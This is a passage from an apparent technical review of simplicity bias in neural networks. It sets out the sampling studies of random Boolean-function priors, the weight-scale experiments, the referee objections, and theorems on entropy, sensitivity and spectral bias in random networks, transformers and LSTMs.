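A uniform distribution also satisfies the upper bound. If all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally probable, each would have probability 2^(−128). None would exceed its upper bound, because no function needs a program much longer than 128 bits. The statistical lower bound would also hold, because nearly every draw would be a complex function with a probability very close to its upper bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues claim that any strong bias must favour simple outputs, but they accept that the theory does not prove that a map is biased.

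In deep networks with tanh units, which map each number smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, the simplicity bias starts to disappear once the random weights are spread widely enough. Mingard and colleagues note that P(f) then approaches a uniform distribution, and that the coding-theorem bound still holds but becomes loose for simple functions. The coding argument applies equally to these networks and to those that generalise, so the strength of a network's bias has to be measured or proved separately.

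Louis's group also points to the formula's success on unrelated systems. Dingle and colleagues tested it in 2018 on these maps, among others:

| Map | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that receive half the inputs | Slope a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequence of 55 letters | Pattern of bonds | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Model of a biological clock | 15 parameters | Rises and falls of a concentration over time | 2% | 0.31 |
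| Financial trading model | Random noise | Whether a price is above or below its usual level at each of 40 steps | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Model of plant growth | Growth rules | Branching shape | 3% | 0.13 |

In each case they calculated the slope from the number of outputs and the largest complexity, without fitting it to the measured probabilities, and it matched the upper edge of the data well. This is good evidence that the formula works for smaller outputs than the proof covers, but weaker evidence about program length in general, because smoothness could account for some of the results. The clock and trading models turn a curve over time into a string, and slowly changing curves give compressible strings.

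The successes also leave open which maps are biased. In 2020 experiments, Dingle and colleagues found that some randomly built transducers had no bias, but all the biased ones favoured simple outputs. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes the question of which systems show simplicity bias as still undecided.

### One function against a random draw

Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't imply that a random draw is likely to be simple, because complex outputs may be far more numerous. There are about 2^K functions whose shortest program has K bits. If each has probability of about 2^(−K), as in Levin's theorem, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is still a large change from a uniform choice, under which almost every draw is close to maximally complex.

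If P(f) falls more slowly, complex functions dominate. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights of a ten-layer tanh network from a wide distribution and estimated that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the functions they sampled were still mostly complex. The network also generalised much worse on simple targets than it did with a narrower weight distribution, which produced functions almost evenly across levels of complexity.

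Another argument for the stronger claim starts from trained networks. If training usually produces simple functions, and if it reaches each function that fits the data about as often as random weights that fit the data do, then those random weights must usually give simple functions too. Both premises are empirical, and neither follows from the coding theorem.

### Which simple functions

The bound applies to every simple map, so it doesn't determine which simple outputs a particular map favours. Alaskandarani and Dingle compared strings with the same estimated complexity and counted how often each switched between 0 and 1. In three of their four maps, strings with more switches tended to be less probable. For the simplest transducer outputs they examined, the correlation was −0.95, though it was much weaker at higher complexities. Alaskandarani and Dingle conjecture that natural systems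 tend to disfavour change, which would be a preference for smoothness as well as any preference for short programs.

A network can also be biased the opposite way. Suppose a network gives all seven input bits the same weight w, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 when the cosine of the total is positive. Its output then depends only on the number of 1s in the input. If w and b are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π, the network computes parity whenever w is close enough to π and b is in the right range, which happens in one draw out of 28. It computes majority in one draw out of 56. This network has a very short description and satisfies the same inequality as the standard networks that almost never produce parity, yet it produces parity twice as often as majority.

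## What sampling random networks shows

The coding theorem gives an upper bound on each function's probability, but it doesn't determine how strong a network's bias is. On small problems, researchers can measure the bias by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears.

### Ten billion draws

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for their seven-input network. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. For each draw, they ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the resulting table of 0s and 1s. The share of draws that produce a given table estimates P(f). They made 10^10 draws from one distribution of weights and 10^7 from each of several others, some Gaussian and some uniform.

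If all 2^128 functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10^18. But the network produced many functions repeatedly, and the choice of weight distribution barely changed the overall pattern.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank:

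P(r) = 1 / (r ln N),

where r is the rank and N = 2^128 is the number of functions. The factor ln N, about 88.7, makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1, so the formula has no constants to adjust. It gives the top function a probability of about 1.1%, the tenth about 0.11%, and the last about 3 × 10^(−41).

The law can only describe the overall trend. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights turns every function into its opposite with no change in probability. Functions therefore come in equally probable pairs, whereas the law makes the most probable function twice as probable as the next.

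### What was measured and what was extrapolated

The probabilities given by the formula span about 39 orders of magnitude from the first rank to the last. Ten billion draws can cover at most ten orders of magnitude, because any given function with a probability far below 10^(−10) will probably never appear. The formula gives about 110 million functions a probability above that level. They are a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10^38 functions and have only about a fifth of the total probability. So even if the fit is exactly right, most draws produce functions from the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

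Valle Pérez and colleagues based the figure of 39 orders of magnitude on how well a curve with no adjustable constants fits the measured part. They also argued that once a network can express every function, adding weights should hardly change P(f), because the formula depends only on the number of functions.

Smaller problems allow a partial check on the rare end of the curve. With four input bits there are only 65,536 functions, so a uniform choice would give each a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−5). Mingard and colleagues drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times on this problem and observed functions far rarer than that. The network makes some functions much less probable than a uniform choice would, but this check covers at most eight orders of magnitude.

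### The complexity of the frequent functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted P(f) against LZ complexity to see which functions are frequent, since a plot of probability against rank doesn't show this. They used 100 million parameter samples from a uniform distribution. All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity, and the points fell below a sloping line, as the coding-theorem bound predicts.

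Functions that appeared only once were left out, because their measured frequency is 10^(−8) whatever their true probability is. A function with probability 10^(−30) that turned up by chance would sit in the same row of the plot as one with probability 10^(−8), so that row can't be used to estimate the slope.

The plot therefore covers only the frequent functions, and is good evidence that these have compressible tables. But P(f) also fell as the size of the smallest formula increased, and as two measures of how often the output changes between neighbouring inputs increased, so the result fits a preference for smoothness equally well.

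### The check on CIFAR-10 images

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This kind of network applies the same small filters across a whole picture. They drew its weights at random 250 times and recorded the labels it gave the images each time. There are too many possible labellings to estimate their probabilities by counting, so they calculated the probability of each recorded labelling instead.

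The calculation uses the fact that an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its raw outputs for any fixed list of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel, which depends on the architecture and the spread of the weights, gives the correlation between the outputs for any two images. The probability of a labelling is then the probability that all 1,000 outputs have the signs that match the labels. Computing this exactly is impractical, so the researchers used a standard approximation.

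They tested the Gaussian process against direct counting on ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have only 1,024 possible two-class labellings. The two methods agreed very closely over ten million draws from a fully connected network with two layers of 784 units. On sets of 1,000 inputs, where counting is impossible, two ways of approximating the probability gave logarithms that differed by less than about 10%. That can still be a large error in the probability itself. If the true probability were 10^(−200), a 10% error in the logarithm would change it by a factor of 10^20.

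The calculated probabilities correlated strongly with the critical sample ratio, which for images is the share whose label can be changed by a small change in pixel values. More probable labellings had fewer such images. The result extends the simplicity bias to a more realistic network, but only for a measure of smoothness, because the test did not estimate program length.

### Changing the strength of the bias

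A correlation between simplicity bias and generalisation doesn't show that the bias causes generalisation. All ordinary networks seem to have the bias, so some other property they share might make them generalise. Mingard and colleagues raise this as a weakness of earlier work, including their own group's. In their 2025 study, they address it by weakening the bias and checking whether generalisation suffers.

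The experiments used tanh networks, whose simplicity bias weakens as the random weights spread more widely around zero. The weight scale σ_w measures this spread. At small σ_w, in what physicists call the ordered regime, each layer makes the network's responses to two different inputs more alike, and after many layers the responses are almost identical. At large σ_w, in the chaotic regime, units sit close to −1 or 1, and a small change in input can flip a unit from one to the other. Each layer then amplifies differences, and after many layers the responses to two similar inputs are largely unrelated.

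Mingard and colleagues derive the uniform prior for the chaotic extreme, where width, depth and weight scale are all infinite. Outputs for different inputs are then uncorrelated, so each label is an independent coin flip. The transition to chaos is sharp only at infinite depth, where it occurs at σ_w = 1. In a ten-layer network it is gradual and becomes noticeable at about σ_w = 1.5.

The weight scale directly controls sensitivity, which is how much the network's output differs between similar inputs. Changing the scale therefore changes the bias towards smooth functions, and the bias towards low LZ complexity changes with it. The experiment can show whether the two biases together matter for generalisation, but not which one is responsible.

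The main experiment used ten hidden layers of 40 units and the same seven-bit functions, with σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior was nearly identical to that of a ReLU network and followed the same Zipf curve. The curve flattened as σ_w rose, and at σ_w = 8 all 100 million draws gave different functions. The researchers therefore had to extrapolate to estimate that this network's simplest functions are still 10^25 times as probable as the average function. They extended a trend in the complexity of the sampled functions to lower complexities, where they had no samples. They found the same trend on five-bit functions, where 100 million draws do reach the simplest functions at σ_w = 8.

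### Counting by complexity level

To weigh this bias against the growing number of complex functions, Mingard and colleagues looked at the total probability of each complexity level,

P(K) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f with complexity K.

Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. Since level K contains about 2^K functions, P(K) is proportional to

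2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two factors cancel, as they do in Levin's theorem. Values slightly below 1 change the outcome greatly. Over a range of 128 bits, α = 0.8 makes each of the simplest functions more than 10^30 times as probable as each of the most complex ones. But the highest complexity level as a whole is still about 50 million times as probable as the lowest, because it contains so many more functions.

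The same cancellation follows from Zipf's law. If P(r) = 1/(r ln N), the functions between rank r and rank 2r have a combined probability of ln 2 / ln N, which is 1/128 for any r. If ranking the functions by probability also orders them from simplest to most complex, each extra bit of complexity doubles the rank, and each of the 128 complexity levels has the same probability. The two orders can't match exactly, because some simple functions are rare, but the argument explains why a network that follows the Zipf curve should have a nearly flat P(K).

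The measured P(K) was nearly flat at scale 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions at scale 8. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity has to be about as strong as the growth in the number of functions with complexity. When P(K) is flat, simple and complex functions are about equally likely before training, and the data can then favour whichever level of complexity fits.

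The flatness depends partly on how complexity is measured. LZ complexity spreads out the top of the scale, where random 128-bit tables reach values as high as 179, so the number of functions at each level does not follow 2^K exactly. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison using entropy and formula size. The curves differed in detail, but by every measure the scale-8 network was much closer to a uniform choice of functions than the scale-1 network.

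### Errors on the 64 held-out inputs

Next, the researchers trained the networks with advSGD, a variant of SGD from the 2018 paper. They picked target functions with a range of LZ complexities and trained 1,000 times on each. Each run started from new random weights and used 64 randomly chosen inputs as training data. It stopped once the network got all 64 right, and the researchers then counted its errors on the other 64 inputs.

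The scale-1 network made far fewer errors than the scale-8 network on simple targets. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones. The scale-1 network usually arrived at a function simpler than the target, while the scale-8 network usually arrived at a more complex one.

How the researchers made their targets limits what the result shows about complexity. They randomly shuffled tables containing some number of 1s and sorted the results by LZ complexity. A shuffled table has low LZ complexity mainly when almost all its entries are equal, so the simple targets in this test were mostly close to constant. A learner that always predicted the more common output would do well on them too. The researchers acknowledge that their method favours low-entropy functions. The 2018 experiment with balanced targets is better evidence that the advantage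 extends beyond nearly constant functions.

Changing the weight scale also changes where training starts, so the two networks differ in more than their priors. ReLU networks are a useful control because their P(f) hardly changes with σ_w. Mingard and colleagues describe the ReLU results in their replies to referees, which *Nature Communications* published as the *Peer Review File*. With cross-entropy loss, which the main experiment used, ReLU networks still generalised well at larger weight scales. This supports the view that the tanh networks generalised worse because their prior changed. But with mean squared error, the ReLU networks also generalised worse at larger scales, although their prior was almost the same. The weight scale can therefore harm generalisation without weakening the simplicity bias.

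### Capping the complexity

Mingard and colleagues also studied the bias by imposing simplicity directly, using learners that discard every function above a chosen LZ complexity. They trained each learner on 100 of the 128 inputs. That leaves 2^28 (about 268 million) functions that fit the training data, few enough to list completely.

When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. They made the fewest errors when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the error of a learner with no bias of its own grew in proportion to the cap. Classical learning theory predicts this. If H is the set of allowed functions and m the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of a function that fits them all is at most

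(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Since the number of allowed functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity, each extra bit adds ln 2 / 100, or about 0.7 percentage points, to this limit.

For the scale-1 network, raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference, because the network rarely produced the more complex functions that a higher cap allows. In 10,000 samples, it produced no fitting function with an LZ complexity above about 70. The scale-8 network, which had the same architecture and data, produced none below about 70.

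LZ complexity fails to predict success on two targets, parity and a function that repeats the pattern 1001 through the whole table. Mingard and colleagues first tried five-bit versions, with 16 of the 32 inputs as training data. The scale-1 network did not generalise very well on the repeating pattern, and it did worse than guessing on parity. On the seven-bit versions, with 100 of 128 inputs as training data, it generalised well on both. A low prior probability thus made these functions harder to learn, but the network could still learn them once the training data covered most of the table.

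### Predicting the trained distribution

If training mostly follows the prior, we should be able to predict the complexity of trained networks without training any. The prediction is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which Mingard and colleagues averaged over training sets. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of roughly (1 − ε)^m, so the likelihood falls as the error rate or the size of the training set increases.

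With 2^128 functions they couldn't sum over all of them, so they worked with complexity levels:

predicted P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m over the five most accurate functions at level K.

The researchers took P(K) from random networks, without using the target, and computed the second factor from the target alone. They multiplied the two, rescaled the result to sum to 1, and compared it with the functions that 1,000 trained networks had found.

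The prediction matched the main features of the trained distributions for several targets and training set sizes, at both weight scales. Using the single best function or the best 50 at each level, instead of the best five, made little difference. The researchers call the approximation rather crude and justify it mainly by its success.

With a lot of training data, some agreement is inevitable, because only functions close to the target can fit. These have roughly the target's complexity, so almost any prior would give a similar prediction. The difference between the two weight scales is more informative, because the same likelihood combined with two different priors gave two different distributions, and each resembled the one found by the corresponding trained networks. But the test compares only complexity levels, so it doesn't show whether training finds each function as often as random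 sampling would.

### The step to image data

Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they classified every training image correctly. Test error rose with weight scale and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On 1,000 MNIST images, random ten-layer networks also produced labellings with higher critical sample ratios at weight scale 2 than at scale 1.

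They then made the target more complex by replacing 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. The network with the stronger bias kept its advantage, but the advantage shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. They could not calculate likelihoods for problems of this size, so they could not repeat their prediction from prior and likelihood. They argue from the resemblance to the Boolean results that the same mechanism is at work.

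### What the referees disputed

The referees disagreed about how much a seven-bit problem can show. In the *Peer Review File*, Reviewer 2 called the network "extremely unrealistic" and suggested limiting the title's claim to ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. Reviewer 2 also considered the image results too weak to support the general conclusion, and did not change position after the first reply. Reviewer 3 liked the small, controllable problem and recommended publication, but asked for a statistical comparison of the predicted and trained distributions and more prominence for the larger tests.

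Mingard and colleagues compare their seven-bit problem to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that physicists use because it keeps the behaviour they want to explain. They argue that the seven-bit problem likewise keeps the whole puzzle of why networks don't overfit. They also report similar results for networks of effectively infinite width, and they added the statistical comparison.

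They also ran a test with 128 input bits instead of seven. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger weight scale did not generalise at all. This helps answer the complaint about size, though the test used trained networks and artificial targets. With 2^128 possible inputs, nobody can write out a function's full table, let alone count how often random weights produce it.

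None of the referees challenged the use of LZ complexity, and Reviewer 4 describes it as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. This is a gap in the review, because the article's title and abstract make a claim about Kolmogorov simplicity, but the measures used as evidence can't distinguish it from smoothness. Beyond fully connected networks on Boolean inputs, the sampling evidence comes mostly from the measures closest to smoothness, which are the critical sample ratio for images and sensitivity for the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues studied.

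Reviewer 4's main objection was that theorists already understand fairly well why very wide networks generalise. These networks are equivalent to kernel methods, whose predictions are weighted sums of a fixed set of functions. Kernel methods learn quickly when a few heavily weighted functions are enough to describe the target. In this account, networks succeed because they prefer low-frequency functions, which is called spectral bias, and the data match that preference.

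Mingard and colleagues accept these results but say the results don't explain why the network and the data match. They think an explanation has to consider all the functions a network could have found but didn't, as the 2^K argument does. This answer satisfied Reviewer 4, who recommended publication. The argument so far applies only to functions with discrete outputs. Mingard and colleagues write that they can calculate the error for continuous functions in some cases, but have tried and failed to find an equivalent argument for them.

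## Random networks favour unbalanced, insensitive and low-frequency functions

The sampling experiments can't distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for smoothness. Several theorems describe more specifically which functions random networks often produce, and none involves program length.

### Counting the inputs mapped to 1

The simplest of these theorems concerns a perceptron with no added constant, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its weights can come from any distribution in which every combination of plus and minus signs is equally likely, such as independent Gaussians centred on zero.

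With two inputs there are four combinations of signs, each with probability 1/4. Suppose that w₁ is further from zero than w₂:

| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Inputs mapped to 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | OR |
| + | − | 10, 11 | Copy of the first input |
| − | + | 01 | Second input but not the first |
| − | − | none | Constant 0 |

If w₂ is further from zero, the two inputs swap roles. Either way, the number of inputs mapped to 1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. The constant function 0 and OR each appear in a quarter of the draws, four other functions appear in an eighth each, and the remaining ten never appear. AND would need two weights that are zero or negative but have a positive sum. XOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

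The perceptron can produce OR but not AND because its threshold is fixed at zero. With both weights equal to 1 and an added constant of −1.5, it would compute AND. The two functions have the same entropy, so entropy alone doesn't determine a function's probability.

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and colleagues prove the general result. If T is the number of inputs mapped to 1, then

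P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The proof depends on showing that, if the weights' absolute values are fixed, each combination of signs gives a different T. One way to show this is to rank the 2^n subsets of the weights by total absolute value. Ties have probability zero for Gaussian weights. Let N be the subset of negative weights. Each input corresponds to a different subset, made up of the positive weights it switches on and the negative weights it leaves off. The weighted sum for that input equals this subset's total minus N's total, so the output is 1 exactly when the subset ranks above N. T is therefore the number of subsets that rank above N. Since N is equally likely to be any subset, T is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1.

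For seven inputs, the constant function 0 has a probability of 1/128. The perceptron can express exactly seven functions with a single 1, and they share another 1/128. Many more functions have about as many 1s as 0s, but each value of T, the number of 1s, still has a total probability of only 1/128, so each of these functions is much rarer on average. The perceptron produces a function with five or fewer 1s in about 5% of draws, whereas a uniform choice among all 2^128 functions would do so about once in 10^30 draws.

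Unlike the coding theorem, this result proves that a bias exists. It also implies a bias towards short formulas, because a function with t ones needs fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) logical connectives.

The perceptron favours some functions over others with the same entropy. Among seven-input functions with exactly 64 ones, the most probable in the samples were the seven that copy a single input bit, which the researchers describe as very simple. These functions have an average sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible for a function with equally many 0s and 1s. Differences in probability among functions with the same number of ones depend on the shape of the weight distribution, and uniform weights gave a weaker preference for simple functions than Gaussian weights.

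### Added constants, layers and formulas

Adding a random constant to the weighted sum usually makes low-entropy functions even more likely. If the constant is large compared with the weights, it determines the output for every input, and the two constant functions each have probability close to 1/2.

ReLU layers have a similar effect. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks without added constants, an extra ReLU layer never raises the average entropy for any set of inputs, and lowers it whenever some inputs are not perfectly correlated with each other. With added constants, the result requires either large enough constants or a network that already has enough layers. Linear layers leave the distribution of T unchanged.

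This bias can become too strong to be useful, because a very deep network of this kind almost always computes a constant function. The bias also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If they are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron with no constant term gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are 1 and its entropy is always maximal. The researchers call this the only exception they found, and the usual bias returned when they added layers or a large enough constant term.

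Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, connected random weights to formulas more directly by studying a simplified network with discrete weights, whose architectures correspond one to one with sums of products. In this network, a function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest sum of products. Parity is among the most complex functions by this measure, even though a short program can compute it. Because the model is close to a logical formula by design, the result is stronger evidence about the model than about ordinary networks.

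### How far an input has to move

Entropy doesn't depend on which inputs share an output. De Palma and colleagues studied something closer to smoothness, which is how many bits of an input one has to change before a wide random network gives a different answer. They encoded the bits as −1 and +1 and proved two results for long inputs:

- With ReLU units, the nearest input with a different output is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits away.
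- If the bits change in random order, the average number of changes before the output switches grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3.

A function chosen uniformly at random changes its output after, on average, one well-chosen bit flip or two random ones, however long the input is. For an MNIST image converted to black and white, which has 784 bits, the formulas give about 4 well-chosen flips or about 260 random ones before a random network's output changes.

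De Palma and colleagues explain the difference between √n and n with a rough calculation. If the network's raw output is scaled to a typical size of 1, changing one bit shifts it by a random amount of typical size 2/√n. Random shifts partly cancel, so h of them add up to about 2√(h/n), and it takes about n/4 changes to reach zero. Choosing the most effective bit each time gives the largest of n random shifts, about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. These shifts all move the output towards zero, so about √(n / (8 ln n)) of them are enough.

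Simulations with two-layer ReLU networks confirmed the formula for the distance to the nearest input with a different classification, with a measured constant of 0.405 compared with a predicted 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. But the guarantee is weak for short inputs. An exhaustive search found that flipping a single bit could change the classification of 45% of random 50-bit inputs and 29% of random 150-bit inputs. For seven bits the formula gives 0.76, which is less than the smallest possible distance of one bit, so the theorem doesn't constrain the seven-bit problem.

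The researchers caution that "not all simple functions are likely to be generated by random deep networks." They say the probability of generating the parity function is exponentially small in n.

A function can also have both properties in the theorems without having a short program. One example is a majority vote that breaks ties using a recorded list of coin flips. A typical input is about √(n / (2π)) changes away from a tie, which is further than the bound requires.

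De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits. On random bit strings, the number of changes needed to get a different answer stayed close to the untrained value of 4.3. Real images needed more changes, especially those the networks classified correctly. In a set of 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images needed 10.5 changes on average and misclassified ones 2.3. The number of changes needed was therefore correlated with accuracy, but this doesn't show that the insensitivity of random networks caused the accuracy.

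### Why nearby inputs get the same output

The proofs rely on the Gaussian-process limit, which describes random networks of infinite width. For inputs of −1s and +1s, the correlation between a network's raw outputs on two inputs depends only on the fraction of bits on which the inputs agree. If the inputs differ in one bit out of n, the correlation is at least 1 − 2/n for a ReLU network with any number of layers.

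This gives a limit on average sensitivity. Two Gaussian numbers with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Changing one bit out of 784 therefore changes the label with a probability of at most 2.3%, compared with 50% for a random function. Adding up over all the bits,

expected average sensitivity ≤ n × arccos(1 − 2/n) / π ≈ 0.64√n.

For seven bits the limit is 1.73, compared with 2.19 for majority, so wide random ReLU networks are smoother on average than a majority vote. This follows from the correlations alone and requires no argument about compression or programs.

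Other activation functions give the same dependence on n, but the constant factor can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network with large weights can lose nearly all its smoothness.

### The eigenvalues of the kernel

The correlations also determine which frequencies a random network contains. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, show that for inputs of −1s and +1s, the waves χ_S are the eigenfunctions of the kernel. This means that the kernel treats each wave independently and multiplies it by a number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue μ depends only on the wave's degree. A random network's raw output is then

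f(x) = Σ √μ_|S| ω_S χ_S(x),

where the ω_S are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1. A wave with a large eigenvalue tends to have a large coefficient.

In one two-layer ReLU network on seven bits, the degree-0 wave, a constant, accounted for over 80% of the variance. The raw output of such a network is usually a constant plus small variations, and thresholding often removes the variations. In 10,000 draws, one function came up more than 10% of the time. The preferences for unbalanced outputs and for low frequencies are therefore closely related in this case.

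Networks with erf units, which are S-shaped like tanh, behaved differently. Without added constants, they had no even-degree waves, and most of the variance was at degree 1. With larger weights, the variance spread to higher degrees. At 32 layers, all odd degrees had equal eigenvalues, so every function that gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs was equally probable. Yang and Salman conclude that simplicity bias is not universal.

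They do prove a weak version that holds for every fully connected network in this limit, whatever its activation function:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

For seven bits, parity is the wave of degree 7 and copying one bit is a wave of degree 1. No activation function can give parity a larger eigenvalue than copying one bit. This theorem does not apply to the cosine network that produces parity more often than majority, because it assumes independent weights and that network uses the same weight for all seven inputs.

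Yang and Salman show that, for a fixed degree k, the eigenvalue of each wave falls like 1/n^k as the number of inputs n grows, while the number of such waves grows like n^k/k!. High-degree waves can therefore keep a fixed share of the total variance together, though each one contributes very little. With 576 inputs there are about 5 × 10^11 waves of degree 5, so a random network is very unlikely to put most of its weight on any one of them.

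### Spectral bias during training

Low frequencies also have an advantage during training, which researchers call *spectral bias*. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency parts of a target first. For example, if the target is a sum of sine waves, gradient descent fits the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), this order doesn't depend on the waves' amplitudes.

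Spectral bias is a claim about the order in which a network fits its target during training, while the prior over functions describes untrained networks. A network that trains for long enough can also fit the high frequencies in its training data, as the random-label experiments show.

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias by splitting the remaining error into eigenfunctions and comparing how fast each part shrinks. According to Yang and Salman, each step of gradient descent with learning rate α in a very wide network multiplies the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ by (1 − 2αλ). At a small learning rate, an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many steps to learn.

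The eigenvalues in this formula usually come from the neural tangent kernel, which governs training when all the layers change. Random networks have a different kernel, which also governs training when only the last layer changes. Yang and Salman found that the tangent kernel generally gives high degrees a larger share of the variance than the random-network kernel does. In their experiments with 128-bit inputs, training all the layers worked better on complex targets than training only the last one. Random weights and training are thus biased in the same direction, but the strength of the bias can differ.

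The two effects may share a cause. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* also reports that random changes to the weights disturb low frequencies less than high ones. High-frequency functions therefore seem to need precisely set weights, and the 2026 lecture notes argue that they occupy a vanishingly small volume of weight space. Such a property of the parameter-function map would explain why random weights rarely produce these functions and why gradient descent takes longer to reach them.

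### Which components produce the bias

Yang and Salman compared only two activation functions in fully connected networks. The experiments in *Neural Redshift* cover a wider range of designs. The researchers drew random weights for networks with two real-valued inputs and measured the average frequency of the resulting functions. They then changed one component at a time:

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
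|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the added constants | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation. Virtually every random ReLU network had low complexity, at any depth and with any size of weights. Doubling all the weights and constants of a ReLU layer doubles its output without changing the shape of the function. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, larger weights also change the shape, and complexity rose steeply.

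Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, which cancels the effect of larger weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinear step. They kept complexity low for every activation function at any depth.

The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up sine waves with fixed frequencies, and its weights set only the waves' sizes and offsets. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the researchers found it practically useless, so gradient descent doesn't give every architecture a useful bias towards simplicity.

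Another of their experiments bears on whether networks favour short programs or smooth functions. The network receives a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct label is 1 if the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2. The program is essentially the same for the three values tested, M = 10, 7 and 4, with only the number M changed, but the label switches more often as M gets smaller. A ReLU network generalised only for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs.

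Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three versions when the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of the activation. The rapidly varying versions needed a larger multiplier. Gradient descent can therefore find good solutions for these targets, so the ReLU network's failure comes at least partly from its architecture. This is strong evidence that ordinary ReLU networks favour smoothness over short programs. But some activations failed even with a tuned multiplier, so matching the frequency of the target isn't enough for generalisation.

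A preference for low frequencies can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the training label. Networks with a strong low-frequency bias relied on the colour, which had a simple linear relation to the label. Networks with a moderate bias learned the digits better, but those with a still weaker bias learned them less well.

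These frequency measurements come from small networks with two inputs. To test a larger model, the researchers generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, drawing new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. They were less compressible when tanh or sine units replaced the standard activation and more compressible when ReLU did, as in the small networks. This test used only Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a compressible token sequence is not the same as a smooth function from inputs to outputs.

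### Random transformers and recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity directly in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and compared them with LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from step to step. The inputs were mostly 20-bit strings. The researchers divided average sensitivity by input length, so a random function scores about 0.5.

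With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but less so than random functions. Adding layers raised the sensitivity of both, but even 12-layer transformers favoured insensitive functions much more than one-layer LSTMs did. With the smaller random weights that people use to start training, both architectures had low sensitivity, with that of transformers only somewhat lower.

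The researchers aren't sure why transformers are so insensitive. They noticed that random transformers behave as if each position attends to only a few others. Earlier theoretical work shows that transformers with this kind of "hard" attention can compute only functions that have shallow AND/OR circuits, and such functions have low average sensitivity.

During training, both architectures moved from less sensitive to more sensitive functions, roughly as spectral bias would predict. After fitting random labels on 40-bit strings, transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs. On two collections of film reviews, however, trained transformers were no less sensitive than LSTMs, so the difference between random networks doesn't always persist after training on real data.

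The results for parity complicate the claim that random networks favour smooth functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled ten million small random LSTMs and found that about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits. Choosing functions uniformly at random would produce parity less than once in two billion draws. None of ten million random transformers computed parity, but ten million uniform draws would almost certainly have missed it too.

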